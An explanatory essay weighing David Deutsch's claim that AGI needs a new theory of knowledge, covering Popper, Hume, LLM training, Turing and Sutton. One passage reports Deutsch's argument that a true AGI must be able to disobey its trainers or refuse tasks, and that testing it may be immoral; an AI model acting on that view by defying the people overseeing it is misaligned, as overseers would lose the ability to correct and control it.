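# Does Building AGI Require a New Philosophical Theory of Knowledge?

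## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability. Definitions differ, and the physicist David Deutsch uses a demanding one that excludes any program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argued that progress in philosophy is a "prerequisite" for building AGI. He meant progress in epistemology, the study of what knowledge is and how it grows. He thinks the field still lacks an account of how minds create new explanations.

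His position is the theory-first view: a new theory of how minds create explanations must exist before anyone can build an AGI. Supporters of the engineering-first view think people can reach AGI by building and testing systems, with theory following or helping along the way. Supporters of the missing-idea view think current methods lack an essential idea, but a scientific or technical one rather than a philosophical one. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, weighed the last two views in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, or that the field might need one or two more big innovations, and that if pushed he would choose the latter. His candidates included continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning, none of which is a theory of knowledge.

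All three camps agree that AGI is possible. Deutsch's reason is computational universality, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. A working brain is a physical process, so a program could do what a brain does. The camps disagree about how to write that program or find it by other means. This disagreement affects forecasts of AGI, because if Deutsch is right, the growth of today's models in size and skill isn't progress towards it.

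### Predicting a sunrise and explaining one

Suppose someone in London writes down the time of sunrise every morning for ten years and averages the entries for each date. The resulting table will give next year's sunrise times to within a minute or two. It contains only dates and times, with no description of the Sun or the Earth.

We can also explain sunrise by the Earth's rotation. The Earth is a globe that turns once a day on an axis tilted about 23 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbit, and the Sun rises in London when this rotation carries the city into the light. From this account we can work out the times in the table, why London's winter days are short, and why Sydney's short days come in June. We can also work out that in Tromsø, in the Norwegian Arctic, the Sun will not rise for weeks around midwinter. We couldn't learn this from the London table, however carefully it was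 compiled. The account is an example of explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of what is there, how it works and why.

Explanations usually yield predictions too, and almanac makers do calculate their tables from astronomy. So a reader who sees only the printed table cannot tell whether its maker understood how the sky works or only kept good records.

Instrumentalists don't think the difference matters much, because they regard a theory as a tool that only has to work. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, find this attitude among physicists who tell one another to "shut up and calculate" when quantum theory raises awkward questions. Velthoven and Marcus object that such a tool gives a result but no reason to prefer one theory to another, and they regard current AI as this kind of tool.

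AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a harder case than the sunrise table. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, a high fraction of them very accurately. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing its next prediction. He writes only that "perhaps" one could say the system provides or possesses an understanding of protein folding. Like the table, AlphaFold 2 gives predictions without stating reasons, but unlike the table, it covers cases that nobody had measured.

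### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

The record-keeper in London assumes that next year will be like the last ten. In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies this kind of assumption, and philosophers call his question the problem of induction. Induction is the supposed process of deriving general theories, or their probability, from repeated observations.

In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. Any inference from past sunrises to tomorrow's presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, an assumption she calls the Uniformity Principle. That principle needs an argument to support it, and Hume recognised only two kinds of argument.

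- A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, establishes what nobody can deny without contradiction. But a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. "The contrary of every matter of fact is still possible", Hume wrote in the passage that Hume Texts Online reproduces, and his example was that the Sun will not rise tomorrow.
- A probable argument draws on experience: nature has been uniform so far, so it will stay uniform. This uses the Uniformity Principle to support the Uniformity Principle.

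So no chain of reasoning leads from past sunrises to the next one. Hume attributed our expectation of another sunrise to custom, a kind of instinct that works without argument, and he did not advise anyone to stop expecting one.

Karl Popper (1902–1994), the philosopher of science whose work Deutsch builds on, thought the problem of induction insurmountable. He argued that it doesn't damage science because, in his view, scientists never use induction. Instead, they use conjecture and criticism, guessing at solutions to problems and removing errors by argument and testing. His later work condenses this into the schema P₁ → TT → EE → P₂, which stands for initial problem, tentative theory, error elimination and new problem (*Karl Popper*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

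1. **Problem.** A traveller wants to know when the Sun will come up in places where nobody has kept records. Popper starts here and not with observations, because without a problem nobody knows what to observe.
2. **Guess.** The Sun rises and sets once in every twenty-four hours, wherever one stands.
3. **Criticism.** In June the traveller goes north of the Arctic Circle and finds that the Sun does not set. The guess is false as it stands.
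4. **New problem.** Why should latitude make a difference? A tilted, turning globe is a guess at the answer, and it is open to criticism in its turn.

Popper meant the schema to cover practical matters too. Diller (2014), in *Critical rationalism*, quotes Popper's example of Henry Ford, whose problem was transport across the vast spaces of the United States. Ford's tentative theory was a cheap motor car, and the new problem was finding roads and parking places.

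Popper's alternative to induction relies on a logical asymmetry. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The refutation is deductive because the theory implies a prediction, so if the prediction is false, the theory is false. In practice, refutation is less conclusive because instruments err and observers are biased, and Popper accepted that scientists often keep theories that conflict with some of the evidence. He also saw experiment as only one kind of criticism. He wanted scientists to check whether a theory contradicts itself, has any empirical content, and improves on its rivals.

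Popper also rejected the weaker claim that repeated observation makes a theory more probable. Velthoven and Marcus regard this as crucial for AI, since on their reading much of the technology works by raising and lowering probabilities in response to data. Popper argued in part that scientists cannot be seeking high probability, because they want theories with a lot of content, and more content gives a theory more ways of being wrong. For example, "the Sun rises daily in London and in Sydney" cannot be more probable than "the Sun rises daily in London". This argument does not settle whether an observation can raise a theory's probability. Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities, hold that it can.

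Another difficulty for Popper is that many theories remain unrefuted at any time, and some of them contradict each other. "The Sun will go on rising" and "the Sun will rise until next Tuesday and then stop" both fit every sunrise so far. Deduction alone gives no reason to prefer either, yet everyone relies on the first. Popper did call theories better or worse "corroborated" by the tests they had survived, but Henderson doubts that he could do this and keep his account strictly deductive. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, argues that science is inductive and cannot be otherwise, and that the fault lay with philosophers who could not explain induction's success. A theory of AGI based on Popper's account therefore depends on a contested position.

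Popper says little about how people guess at new theories. Diller summarises him as holding that it does not matter where a theory comes from, and that there is no rational method of arriving at one. Popper left the origins of people's convictions to psychology. Scientists can work without an account of guessing because they can already guess, but a programmer who wants a machine to do it has no procedure to implement. This gap troubles Deutsch. Velthoven and Marcus report his view that a breakthrough in philosophy would have to explain how people formulate explanations and criticise them.

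### How engineers make a large language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might fill a gap. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are effectively random too.

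Training repeats a short cycle. Software takes a passage from a huge collection of text and hides a token. In Velthoven and Marcus's example, something "ate the dog food" and the model has to supply "dog". In the models behind most chatbots, the hidden token always comes at the end, so the model has to predict what comes next. A loss function then turns the prediction into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The software uses calculus to work out which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the penalty, makes all those small changes at once, and moves on to the next passage. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, though it has no particular tendency to answer questions or to be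 right.

Engineers usually go on to train the network on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The network attempts a task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, a second network that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks the work, for instance by running code against tests. Suppose the network attempts a mathematics problem eight times and two attempts are correct. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. One common scheme makes the two successful attempts more probable, in proportion to their lead of 0.75 over the average, and the six failures less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.25.

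Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out the steps of a good solution. The grader in the example checks only the final answer, so any steps that lead to a correct one become more likely. The model can therefore earn a high score with text that no person ever wrote, whereas in text prediction the target is always text already in the collection.

Engineers design the layout of the network, choose the training text, and specify the loss function, the graders and the rule for changing parameters. Training then finds the parameter values, which determine the internal procedures that produce the answers. Nobody designs those procedures, and they are hard to work out from the parameters afterwards. According to Beisbart, even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give the outputs they do, or why some models perform so well on new data. An engineer can therefore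 build a system that translates Finnish without being able to say how it does so. The theory-first and engineering-first camps disagree about whether engineers could also build a system that creates explanations without being able to say how it does so.

### What "prerequisite" and "theory" could mean

When Deutsch calls philosophical progress a prerequisite, he could mean that no method people could follow will produce AGI without a new theory of knowledge. A single AGI built by people who had no such theory would refute this claim. He can't mean that AGI is strictly impossible without the theory, because that would conflict with computational universality. A program is a finite string of symbols, and if some string is an AGI, a person typing at random could hit on it.

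He could also mean that AGI without the theory is possible but hopelessly unlikely, like succeeding by random typing. How unlikely it is depends on how the search is done. Training an LLM is also a search through strings of numbers, but a measured error or a score guides every step. Anyone who calls the odds hopeless therefore needs an argument about guided search as well as random search.

The mildest claim is only that the theory would help. Supporters of the engineering-first view can accept that without changing their position. Deutsch makes a stronger claim. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he wrote that without Popper's epistemology, one "cannot even begin to guess" what detailed functionality an AGI must have.

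The missing piece could be a philosophical theory, a scientific theory or a technical invention. These correspond to the three fields Deutsch names when he describes the whole problem as "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". A philosophical theory, such as Popper's account of knowledge, describes what an explanation is or how knowledge grows, and people criticise it mainly by argument. Popper called a theory scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. A theory of how brain circuits form a new concept would be scientific in this sense, since an experiment on brains could refute it. A technical invention is a device or procedure that does a job, such as a network that retains what it learned last week. People judge it by whether it works, and the inventor may not know why it does.

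These categories partly overlap. An account of how minds produce guesses could begin as philosophy, lead to testable claims in psychology and end as an algorithm. Deutsch finds it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI, and once programmed, that idea might look much like one of the breakthroughs Hassabis expects. But Hassabis would look for it by starting from what existing systems do badly, such as remembering and planning, while Deutsch would start from what an explanation is and how anyone comes up with a new one.

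## Deutsch's case that the theory must come first

Deutsch set out his case most fully in "Creative Blocks", an essay that the online magazine *Aeon* published in October 2012. The Oxford Martin School version is the *Guardian*'s abridgement, which omits most of his reasoning about how programmers specify what a program should do. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, says that Deutsch seemed to miss the point in several places in the abridgement, but that the full essay showed he had understood those points very well.

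With the missing steps restored, the argument goes like this:

1. Computational universality implies that some program does what a working brain does, so AGI is possible.
2. What makes something a person, human or artificial, is the ability to create new explanations. A program that lacks this ability isn't an AGI, whatever else it can do.
3. Programmers can't specify the ability by listing inputs and the right output for each.
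4. Nobody can define it by behaviour at all, because a brain cut off from all input and output could still be thinking.
5. Programmers can't breed it by trial and selection, because the judge that picks the winners would need to have the ability already.
6. Programmers therefore need a theory of how minds create explanations, good enough to tell them which programs have the ability before they run any. Nobody has such a theory.

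Deutsch wrote that expecting to create an AGI without first understanding how it works is "like expecting skyscrapers ...". A blog post headed *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes the line.

Deutsch argues by elimination, so even if he is right about lists, definitions and breeding, the theory is necessary only if engineers have no other way to find the program.

Few people in the dispute over AGI reject Deutsch's starting point, computational universality, but some philosophers do. John Searle complained that people have always compared the mind to the most impressive machine of the day, first gears and levers, later steam engines and telephone exchanges, and that the computer is one more metaphor. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a computer, unlike a steam engine, is a universal simulator (quoted in Hackethal, 2024, *Quote check of David Deutsch's 'The Beginning of Infinity'*).

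Conscious Entities raises a different doubt. A computer might reproduce any arrangement of atoms, but no list of arrangements defines a vehicle or a game, because almost anything can serve as a vehicle and we identify vehicles by their purpose. AGI would still be possible, since one simulated brain would be enough. But universality gives a programmer little help, because it implies that some program thinks without showing which one.

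### Ordering an explanation that nobody has

Suppose a customer wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The customer can give the programmers a list of correct conversions: 0 gives 32, 10 gives 50, 100 gives 212, and so on. The programmers may use the formula F = 9C/5 + 32, a stored table, or another method. The customer can use the list to check whether they have succeeded, without knowing how the program works.

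Deutsch then imagines a customer who wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. Another list, this time of acceptable explanations, would not help, because whoever wrote it would already have thought of everything on it, and a program that printed an entry would create nothing new. Deutsch thinks the customer would have to supply the algorithm that creates explanations, which the programmers were supposed to write.

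The weak point here is that a customer can supply a test instead of a list. Someone who wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 doesn't need to know them in advance. If a program outputs 89 and 97, multiplying them shows that the answer is right. Mathematicians can likewise use a proof-checking program to verify each line of a proof that nobody had thought of before.

In the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a commenter applies this objection to dark matter. The commenter argues that a program could generate random hypotheses, work out their implications, check them against existing data and propose further experiments. The commenter grants that this would be slow, but sees that as a problem of efficiency to be solved by engineering. Another participant replies that the slowness is the whole difficulty, and that nobody would get far at a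 conference by proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. When the first commenter says that creativity is "just search", the second answers that this is as correct and as unhelpful as saying dark matter is just physics.

Deutsch accepts part of the objection in a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He agrees that seeking understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, but denies that the search has a predetermined objective. Following Popper, he holds that there is no criterion of truth or of probable truth, least of all for explanations, and that people invent and revise their objectives as they go.

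I think this is a good reply for dark matter. A test can't rely only on agreement with the data, because endless bad hypotheses would pass. For example, "An invisible demon pushes every galaxy exactly as astronomers observe" fits every measurement ever made. To reject it, a test would have to distinguish an explanation from a restatement of the facts. Deutsch's criterion is that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling what it explains. The demon hypothesis fails this criterion because replacing the demon with an angel would fit the observations equally well. But nobody has turned the criterion into a program that can score any proposal it receives. So the argument from specification holds for open-ended explanation, but fails for factoring numbers, proving theorems and other problems with checkable answers.

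Deutsch drew a related distinction in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that Walker hosted. Deutsch said he was a computer program but objected to the assumption that he was running an algorithm. Pinker agreed that a person isn't an algorithm in the sense of a procedure defined by one particular problem, but added there could be an algorithm for human thought as it happens to run.

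Conscious Entities argues that Deutsch's own philosophy faces the same difficulty. A follower of Popper still has to decide which of countless possible hypotheses to try, and Popper doesn't say how. The blogger thinks that people choose by recognition and that recognition can't follow rules. To apply a rule we must first recognise the things it applies to, and if that recognition also followed rules, the regress would never end. One reader answered that the regress can stop at something simple and hardwired.

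The reader's answer looks right. Nobody ever wrote down adequate rules for recognising a face, yet engineers got machines to do it by training networks on labelled photographs. So being unable to state the rules for a task doesn't mean we can't build a machine that does it. Deutsch could point out that the labels provided a way to test the networks' answers, and that new explanations don't come with labels.

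### The brain in a vat

In the full essay, Deutsch also argues against defining AGI by behaviour. He uses the old philosophical thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat, and supposes that scientists temporarily disconnect all its inputs and outputs. The brain goes on thinking and creating explanations, though it does nothing that anyone could observe. Deutsch concludes that thinking can't be a relation between inputs and outputs. In the same *Aeon Magazine* post, he finds it ironic that psychology has largely given up behaviourism while computer scientists still hope to manufacture human-type cognition on "essentially behaviourist lines".

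The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to Deutsch in 2012 and compared the vat with Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give all the right answers and understand nothing. The comparison is apt because both thought experiments separate understanding from behaviour, though Deutsch imagines the reverse case, in which the understanding is present and the behaviour is missing. An engineer could accept both and learn nothing from them about how to build a mind.

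Deutsch doesn't share Searle's conclusion. In the Oxford Martin School text he says that the person is the running program, not the computer. On that view the man with the rulebook is only hardware, and the question is whether the rules amount to a thinking program. A reader in another LessWrong thread, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, makes a similar point, that the man doesn't understand Mandarin even if the instructions he executes do.

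The vat example doesn't prove as much as Deutsch needs, though, because a definition by behaviour can include what a system would do. A calculator in a drawer displays nothing, but we still say it can add because it would give the right answer if someone pressed the keys. In the same way, the disconnected brain would talk about its ideas if someone reconnected it.

Engineers may not need a definition of AGI. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without believing that measles is a rash. Deutsch shares Turing's supposition that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", but adds that this partial ability to recognise success won't help anyone create the successful program. If so, his case depends on showing that builders can't use their judgement of half-finished programs to find a finished one, rather than on the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment.

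### Scoring programs that can't yet think

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of programs, makes random changes to them, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats. To breed an AGI this way, programmers would have to score every candidate's ability to think. The obvious score is performance in the Turing test, in which a human judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is human. Breeding might need millions of these conversations, so programmers would want to automate the judge. Deutsch objects that an automatic judge of thinking would itself have to think, so the programmers would need an AGI before they could start.

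In the 2019 essay, Deutsch considers using human judges, who already have the ability. He imagines a vast collaborative project on the internet in which an AI hones its thinking by talking to people. He objects that this plan assumes the longer a judge stays unsure whether the program is a person, the closer it is to being one, and writes that "there is no reason to expect that".

A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* argues that a judge can be useful with only some information about which candidate is better. The commenter's example is a program that predicts whether other programs will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no such predictor can be right in every case. But anyone can run a target program for a while and see whether it has stopped, which gives some evidence of how good the predictor is. A breeder could use that evidence to select better predictors.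 If the predictors competed, they might also evolve ways to trick one another, and the commenter doesn't find it inconceivable that AGI would eventually result.

So the dispute is over whether a program's score can rise steadily on the way to AGI. Deutsch explains why he doubts this in chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. He expects AI (meaning AGI) to arrive in a "jump to universality", a small change that takes a system from a limited range to an unlimited one. For example, a numeral system that needs a new symbol for each larger unit eventually runs out of symbols, but one with ten digits and a rule about position can express any whole number. Imitation of people, by contrast, can improve by degrees, and Deutsch concludes that such improvement brings a program no closer to the jump.

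Deutsch is more tentative about this in the book than in his later essays. His "guess" is that every AI is a general-purpose explainer, but he allows that there could be intermediate levels and that consciousness might be separable from the rest. He assumes a single jump because these attributes seem to have arrived together in humans and because he knows of no plausible argument that anyone could achieve them separately.

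Some readers of the passage doubt that people are universal explainers. One argues that human memory is finite, and that this limits what a brain can understand. Another points out that if there is an idea no human can think, no human will ever notice it missing. Deutsch answers in the book that computers can make up for any shortage of speed or memory, just as pencil and paper did, and that to suppose some further limit that nothing could remedy is to appeal to the supernatural. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked whether people who cannot explain quantum computing are counterexamples. Deutsch allowed that brain damage can leave someone unable to do even what an ape can do, but said that a failing found in 24 per cent of the population is "definitely not hardware". He thinks such people have the general ability and lack a particular piece of software.

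Even if Deutsch is right about the jump to universality, people might still reach it by steadily improving something else. His own examples of earlier jumps include writing systems and numerals, which people improved for everyday purposes such as keeping accounts, and universality came as a by-product. Engineers who improve a program at many ordinary tasks could in principle stumble on general explanation in the same way.

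### Chimpanzees and the single idea

Deutsch argues from genetics that AGI may be only one idea away. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, he says, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at about 35 million of some three billion letters, plus insertions and deletions, and many of these differences probably have nothing to do with thought.

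A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* finds a gap in this argument. If intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then D is all that separates us from them, but D would do nothing without the others. Similarly, a short patch can add a feature to a word processor, but nobody could write a letter with the patch alone. The argument would be reassuring to someone trying to make a chimpanzee smarter, but an engineer starts without the abilities a chimpanzee already has. As the commenter says, we don't have fully chimp-level machines yet.

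Deutsch has a partial answer, because he has a low opinion of ape cognition. In the Oxford Martin School text, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he takes to show that apes learn useful behaviours from each other without ever understanding what the behaviours are for. If ape minds are collections of such behaviours, perhaps ordinary programming could reproduce whatever parts of them an AGI needs. But nobody knows which ape abilities human explanation depends on. An AGI could presumably do without a chimpanzee's skill at climbing, but it is much less clear that it could do without the animal's memory or its grasp of objects and of other animals' intentions.

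Others in the thread question whether the difference lies in individual minds. One recalls, but is not certain, that the economist Robin Hanson attributed human success mostly to being better at passing things on. The commenter notes that chimpanzees have invented tools, such as spears for hunting bush babies, but they seem to spread the methods by accident, and the inventions tend not to last. Deutsch also puts imitation at the centre of human evolution in his 2019 essay, but he holds that people can't copy a complicated new behaviour without explaining it to themselves. Someone who watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess that both are steps towards a fire.

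The genetic argument supports trying to find the program by search as much as trying to find it by thought. If the step from ape to human is small, a blind search that starts near the ape level has a short way to go.

### Why Deutsch rejects training

The 2012 essay is mostly about writing a program to a specification, and *Beyond Reward and Punishment* extends the argument to training. Deutsch says that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", and concludes that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Text prediction and reinforcement learning, which produce today's LLMs, both use that technique.

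Deutsch uses chess as an example. The tree of possible continuations from any position is finite but far too large to search completely. Turing designed a chess program in 1948, and Deutsch claims that every improvement since then has come from confining the search more narrowly to the branches likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, invent a different game, or refuse to play. A chess engine can't consider any of these options, and that limitation is why it plays so well. So Deutsch thinks a programmer who keeps narrowing a program towards a fixed goal is moving away from AGI.

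Deutsch also thinks tests fail because a thinker must be able to disobey. He asks the reader to imagine Disobedience as a compulsory school subject with an exam at the end of term. A program that disobeys because its trainers reward disobedience is still obeying them. He compares creating an AGI to raising a child, and thinks that controlling either by reward and punishment would damage their creativity. He also expects that testing an AGI while building it risks being counterproductive and even immoral.

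In the chess example, programmers build the goal into how the program chooses its moves. The example doesn't show that every system trained towards a fixed score can aim only at that score. The score determines which changes to the program are kept during training, but the resulting program may have abilities that nobody scored. Whether those abilities could include creating explanations is an empirical question, and Deutsch's own account of human origins is relevant to it.

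### Evolution had no theory

In the LessWrong thread about "Creative Blocks", one participant says it seems unlikely that a genetic algorithm could produce a program able to pass the Turing test. Another answers, "Well, we have one case of it working". That case is the human mind, which natural selection produced without a theory of knowledge and without a judge that could already think.

Deutsch's explanation of how this happened strengthens the objection. He argues that the human brain evolved because it helped people preserve cultural knowledge. People who could copy their elders' complicated skills did better, and copying them required the ability to guess what each action was for. Most people assume, he says, that the brain evolved because innovation was useful, but then progress should have been rapid as soon as there were thinkers. The record instead shows hundreds of thousands of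 years of near stasis. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress, so the benefits of innovation can't have driven the brain's evolution.

If that is right, selection for faithful copying produced creatures that can invent, argue and disobey. For most of prehistory, this standard was close to the opposite of creativity, since on Deutsch's telling these cultures ruthlessly suppressed new ideas. So in his own account, selection for copying produced the ability to explain because it helped people copy. It is hard to see how he can reconcile this with the general claim that selection needs a judge with the target ability.

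His sympathisers reply that evolutionary algorithms aren't evolution. Brett Hall, who explains Deutsch's philosophy on podcasts, argues this in Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It*. He says that the algorithms don't create artificial entities that evolve under real environmental pressures as living things do, and that much about natural selection is unknown. The title is a saying of Deutsch's, which Hall applies to AGI, arguing that we can't program general intelligence because we don't understand it.

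Hall relies on the saying "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it", which means only that if you understand something, you can program it. The theory-first view needs the converse, that you can't program what you haven't understood. Machine translation is evidence against the converse as a general rule, since its engineers can't explain how their networks translate. Hall's remark about evolutionary algorithms is sounder, because present algorithms may lack something that natural selection has. But that would be a gap in the theory of evolution, and filling it wouldn't require a theory of how minds create explanations.

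A better defence is that evolution is weak evidence about the odds. It had billions of years and a whole planet, and Deutsch calls our ancestors "the only known case of thought starting up anywhere in the universe". We also can't treat that case as a fair sample, because people can ask the question only on a planet where the process worked.

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch asks whether we could cause AGIs to evolve from a population of "ape-type AIs" in a virtual environment. He objects on moral grounds and doesn't claim that the experiment would fail. If it succeeded, he writes, it would be "the most immoral in history", because we don't know how to reach that outcome without creating vast suffering along the way. We also don't know how to keep the AGIs from getting stuck in a static culture, as our ancestors did.

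This leaves room for success, which weakens the claim that the theory is a "prerequisite". If the experiment could work, then people can follow a method that produces AGI without having a theory of explanation, and the theory isn't strictly necessary. Deutsch can still say that success without it is hopelessly unlikely, but this requires both that there is a jump to universality and that no rising score leads up to it. He offers the first as a tentative assumption, and human evolution counts against the second.

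Deutsch's moral claim holds up best. If he is right about the suffering, we ought to have the theory before we make an AGI, just as a surgeon ought to know anatomy before operating. I find that reasonable, but it is advice about how to build an AGI. A company that ignored it might still build one, so forecasters can't use this claim to rule out other approaches.

A weaker reading of Deutsch's claim is that nobody can write an AGI deliberately, knowing why it will work, without a theory of how it works. That is almost certainly true, and hardly anyone in the engineering-first camp would deny it.

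### Chatbots and the case today

In 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, Deutsch wrote that even if chatbots became much better at imitating or fooling humans, that would still be "not a path to AI". *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the chapter. He took a similar position in a talk to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the summary of Deutsch and Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he held that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there was no sign of its being imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He said the two are opposites as computer programs. He still didn't regard LLMs as AGIs in 2025, when he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed what a machine would have to do to convince him.

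Deutsch's argument also applies to AI results in mathematics. When a program proves a theorem that people have already stated, a proof checker can verify the answer, so the task has a testable objective, like converting temperatures. By Deutsch's principles, such a proof could be new and very hard to find and still be no evidence that the program creates explanations. Evidence against him would have to come from work where nobody could have written the test beforehand, such as finding a problem worth solving or a concept that makes sense of scattered results. He made this distinction in 2012, so it isn't an arbitrary way to avoid counterevidence, but it does mean that much visible progress can't count against him.

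*AGI isn't close*, an essay written for the Future Fund Worldview Prize, combines Popper's and Deutsch's ideas with the author's own. It argues that genuine AGI must wait until we better understand how to program thinking and the creation of explanations, and that fear of AGI is unnecessary. Deutsch's essay prompted one of the hosts of a podcast episode called *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks"* to go back to university for a master's degree in artificial intelligence. A decade after the essay was published, he went through it again to see how much Deutsch had got right and how much stood on "less solid ground".

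The blogger at Conscious Entities agreed with Deutsch that programs lacked creative thought and that a philosophical breakthrough might be necessary, but doubted that philosophers would supply it. The blogger suggested that AGI may be one of those things where the practical work comes first and people develop the high theory gradually afterwards.

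## The case that engineering can go first

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed doing the practical work first. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950), which introduced the Turing test, considers how to write a program that could pass it. Turing thought the program would probably need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working steadily at his own rate of a thousand digits a day could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

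Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could write something like it fairly easily. He thought teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again.

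Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it. The experimenter has to be able to tell a better pupil from a worse one, but doesn't need a theory of how the pupil comes to know anything.

Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher can communicate in no other way, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other channels as well, such as orders in a symbolic language. Developers of LLMs face the same limit. A grader that marks a whole answer right or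 wrong gives the network one number for what may be thousands of tokens, while text prediction gives it a penalty for every token.

Turing wrote that a programmer in ordinary computing tries to keep a clear mental picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. The teacher of a learning machine, however, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments that the plan would work, and thought that only the experiment itself could give satisfactory support.

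### Goertzel's painter

Deutsch blames the slow progress of AGI research on missing philosophy. In a 2012 reply, Ben Goertzel gave more ordinary causes: computers were still much weaker than brains, AGI research had received very little money, and it was hard to make the components of a mind work together. Programs for vision, language and planning may each do well alone but help each other little when connected. More computing, money and engineering could solve all three problems without any progress in epistemology.

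Goertzel compared the builder of an AGI to a painter, who can paint a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty. He concluded that people who want AGI should pay philosophers to find a new theory of knowledge if Deutsch is right, but should pay teams to build systems if he himself is right.

The painter analogy is a good reply to the general claim that nobody can make what they can't define, but it fits AGI less well. A painter can look at the canvas and see whether the last brushstroke improved it, and Deutsch denies that builders can judge half-finished minds this way. The painter also has the creative ability already, whereas the builder of an AGI has to produce it in something else. Art teachers would be a closer comparison, since they produce painters without a theory of beauty. But their pupils can already think, and Turing's plan depends on finding a machine that can take the pupil's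 place.

The growth in computing since then has been a rough test of Goertzel's remarks about hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At a steady rate, that is more than a millionfold in a decade. Far more capable systems followed, as we would expect from Goertzel's diagnosis, though Deutsch wouldn't count their skill as progress towards AGI. The evidence fits Goertzel's point about integration less well. His own projects joined separately designed components, but today's LLMs came mostly from training one large network on a great deal of text.

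### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computing is a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same sequence of events in one field after another:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs.
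2. The programs improve in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses much more computing, through search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If a researcher plans for today's computer, adding human knowledge is the only way to improve a program's performance. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computing becomes available. A faster computer doesn't improve a handwritten rule about pawns, but it lets a program that searches examine more positions and a program that learns by playing against itself play more games.

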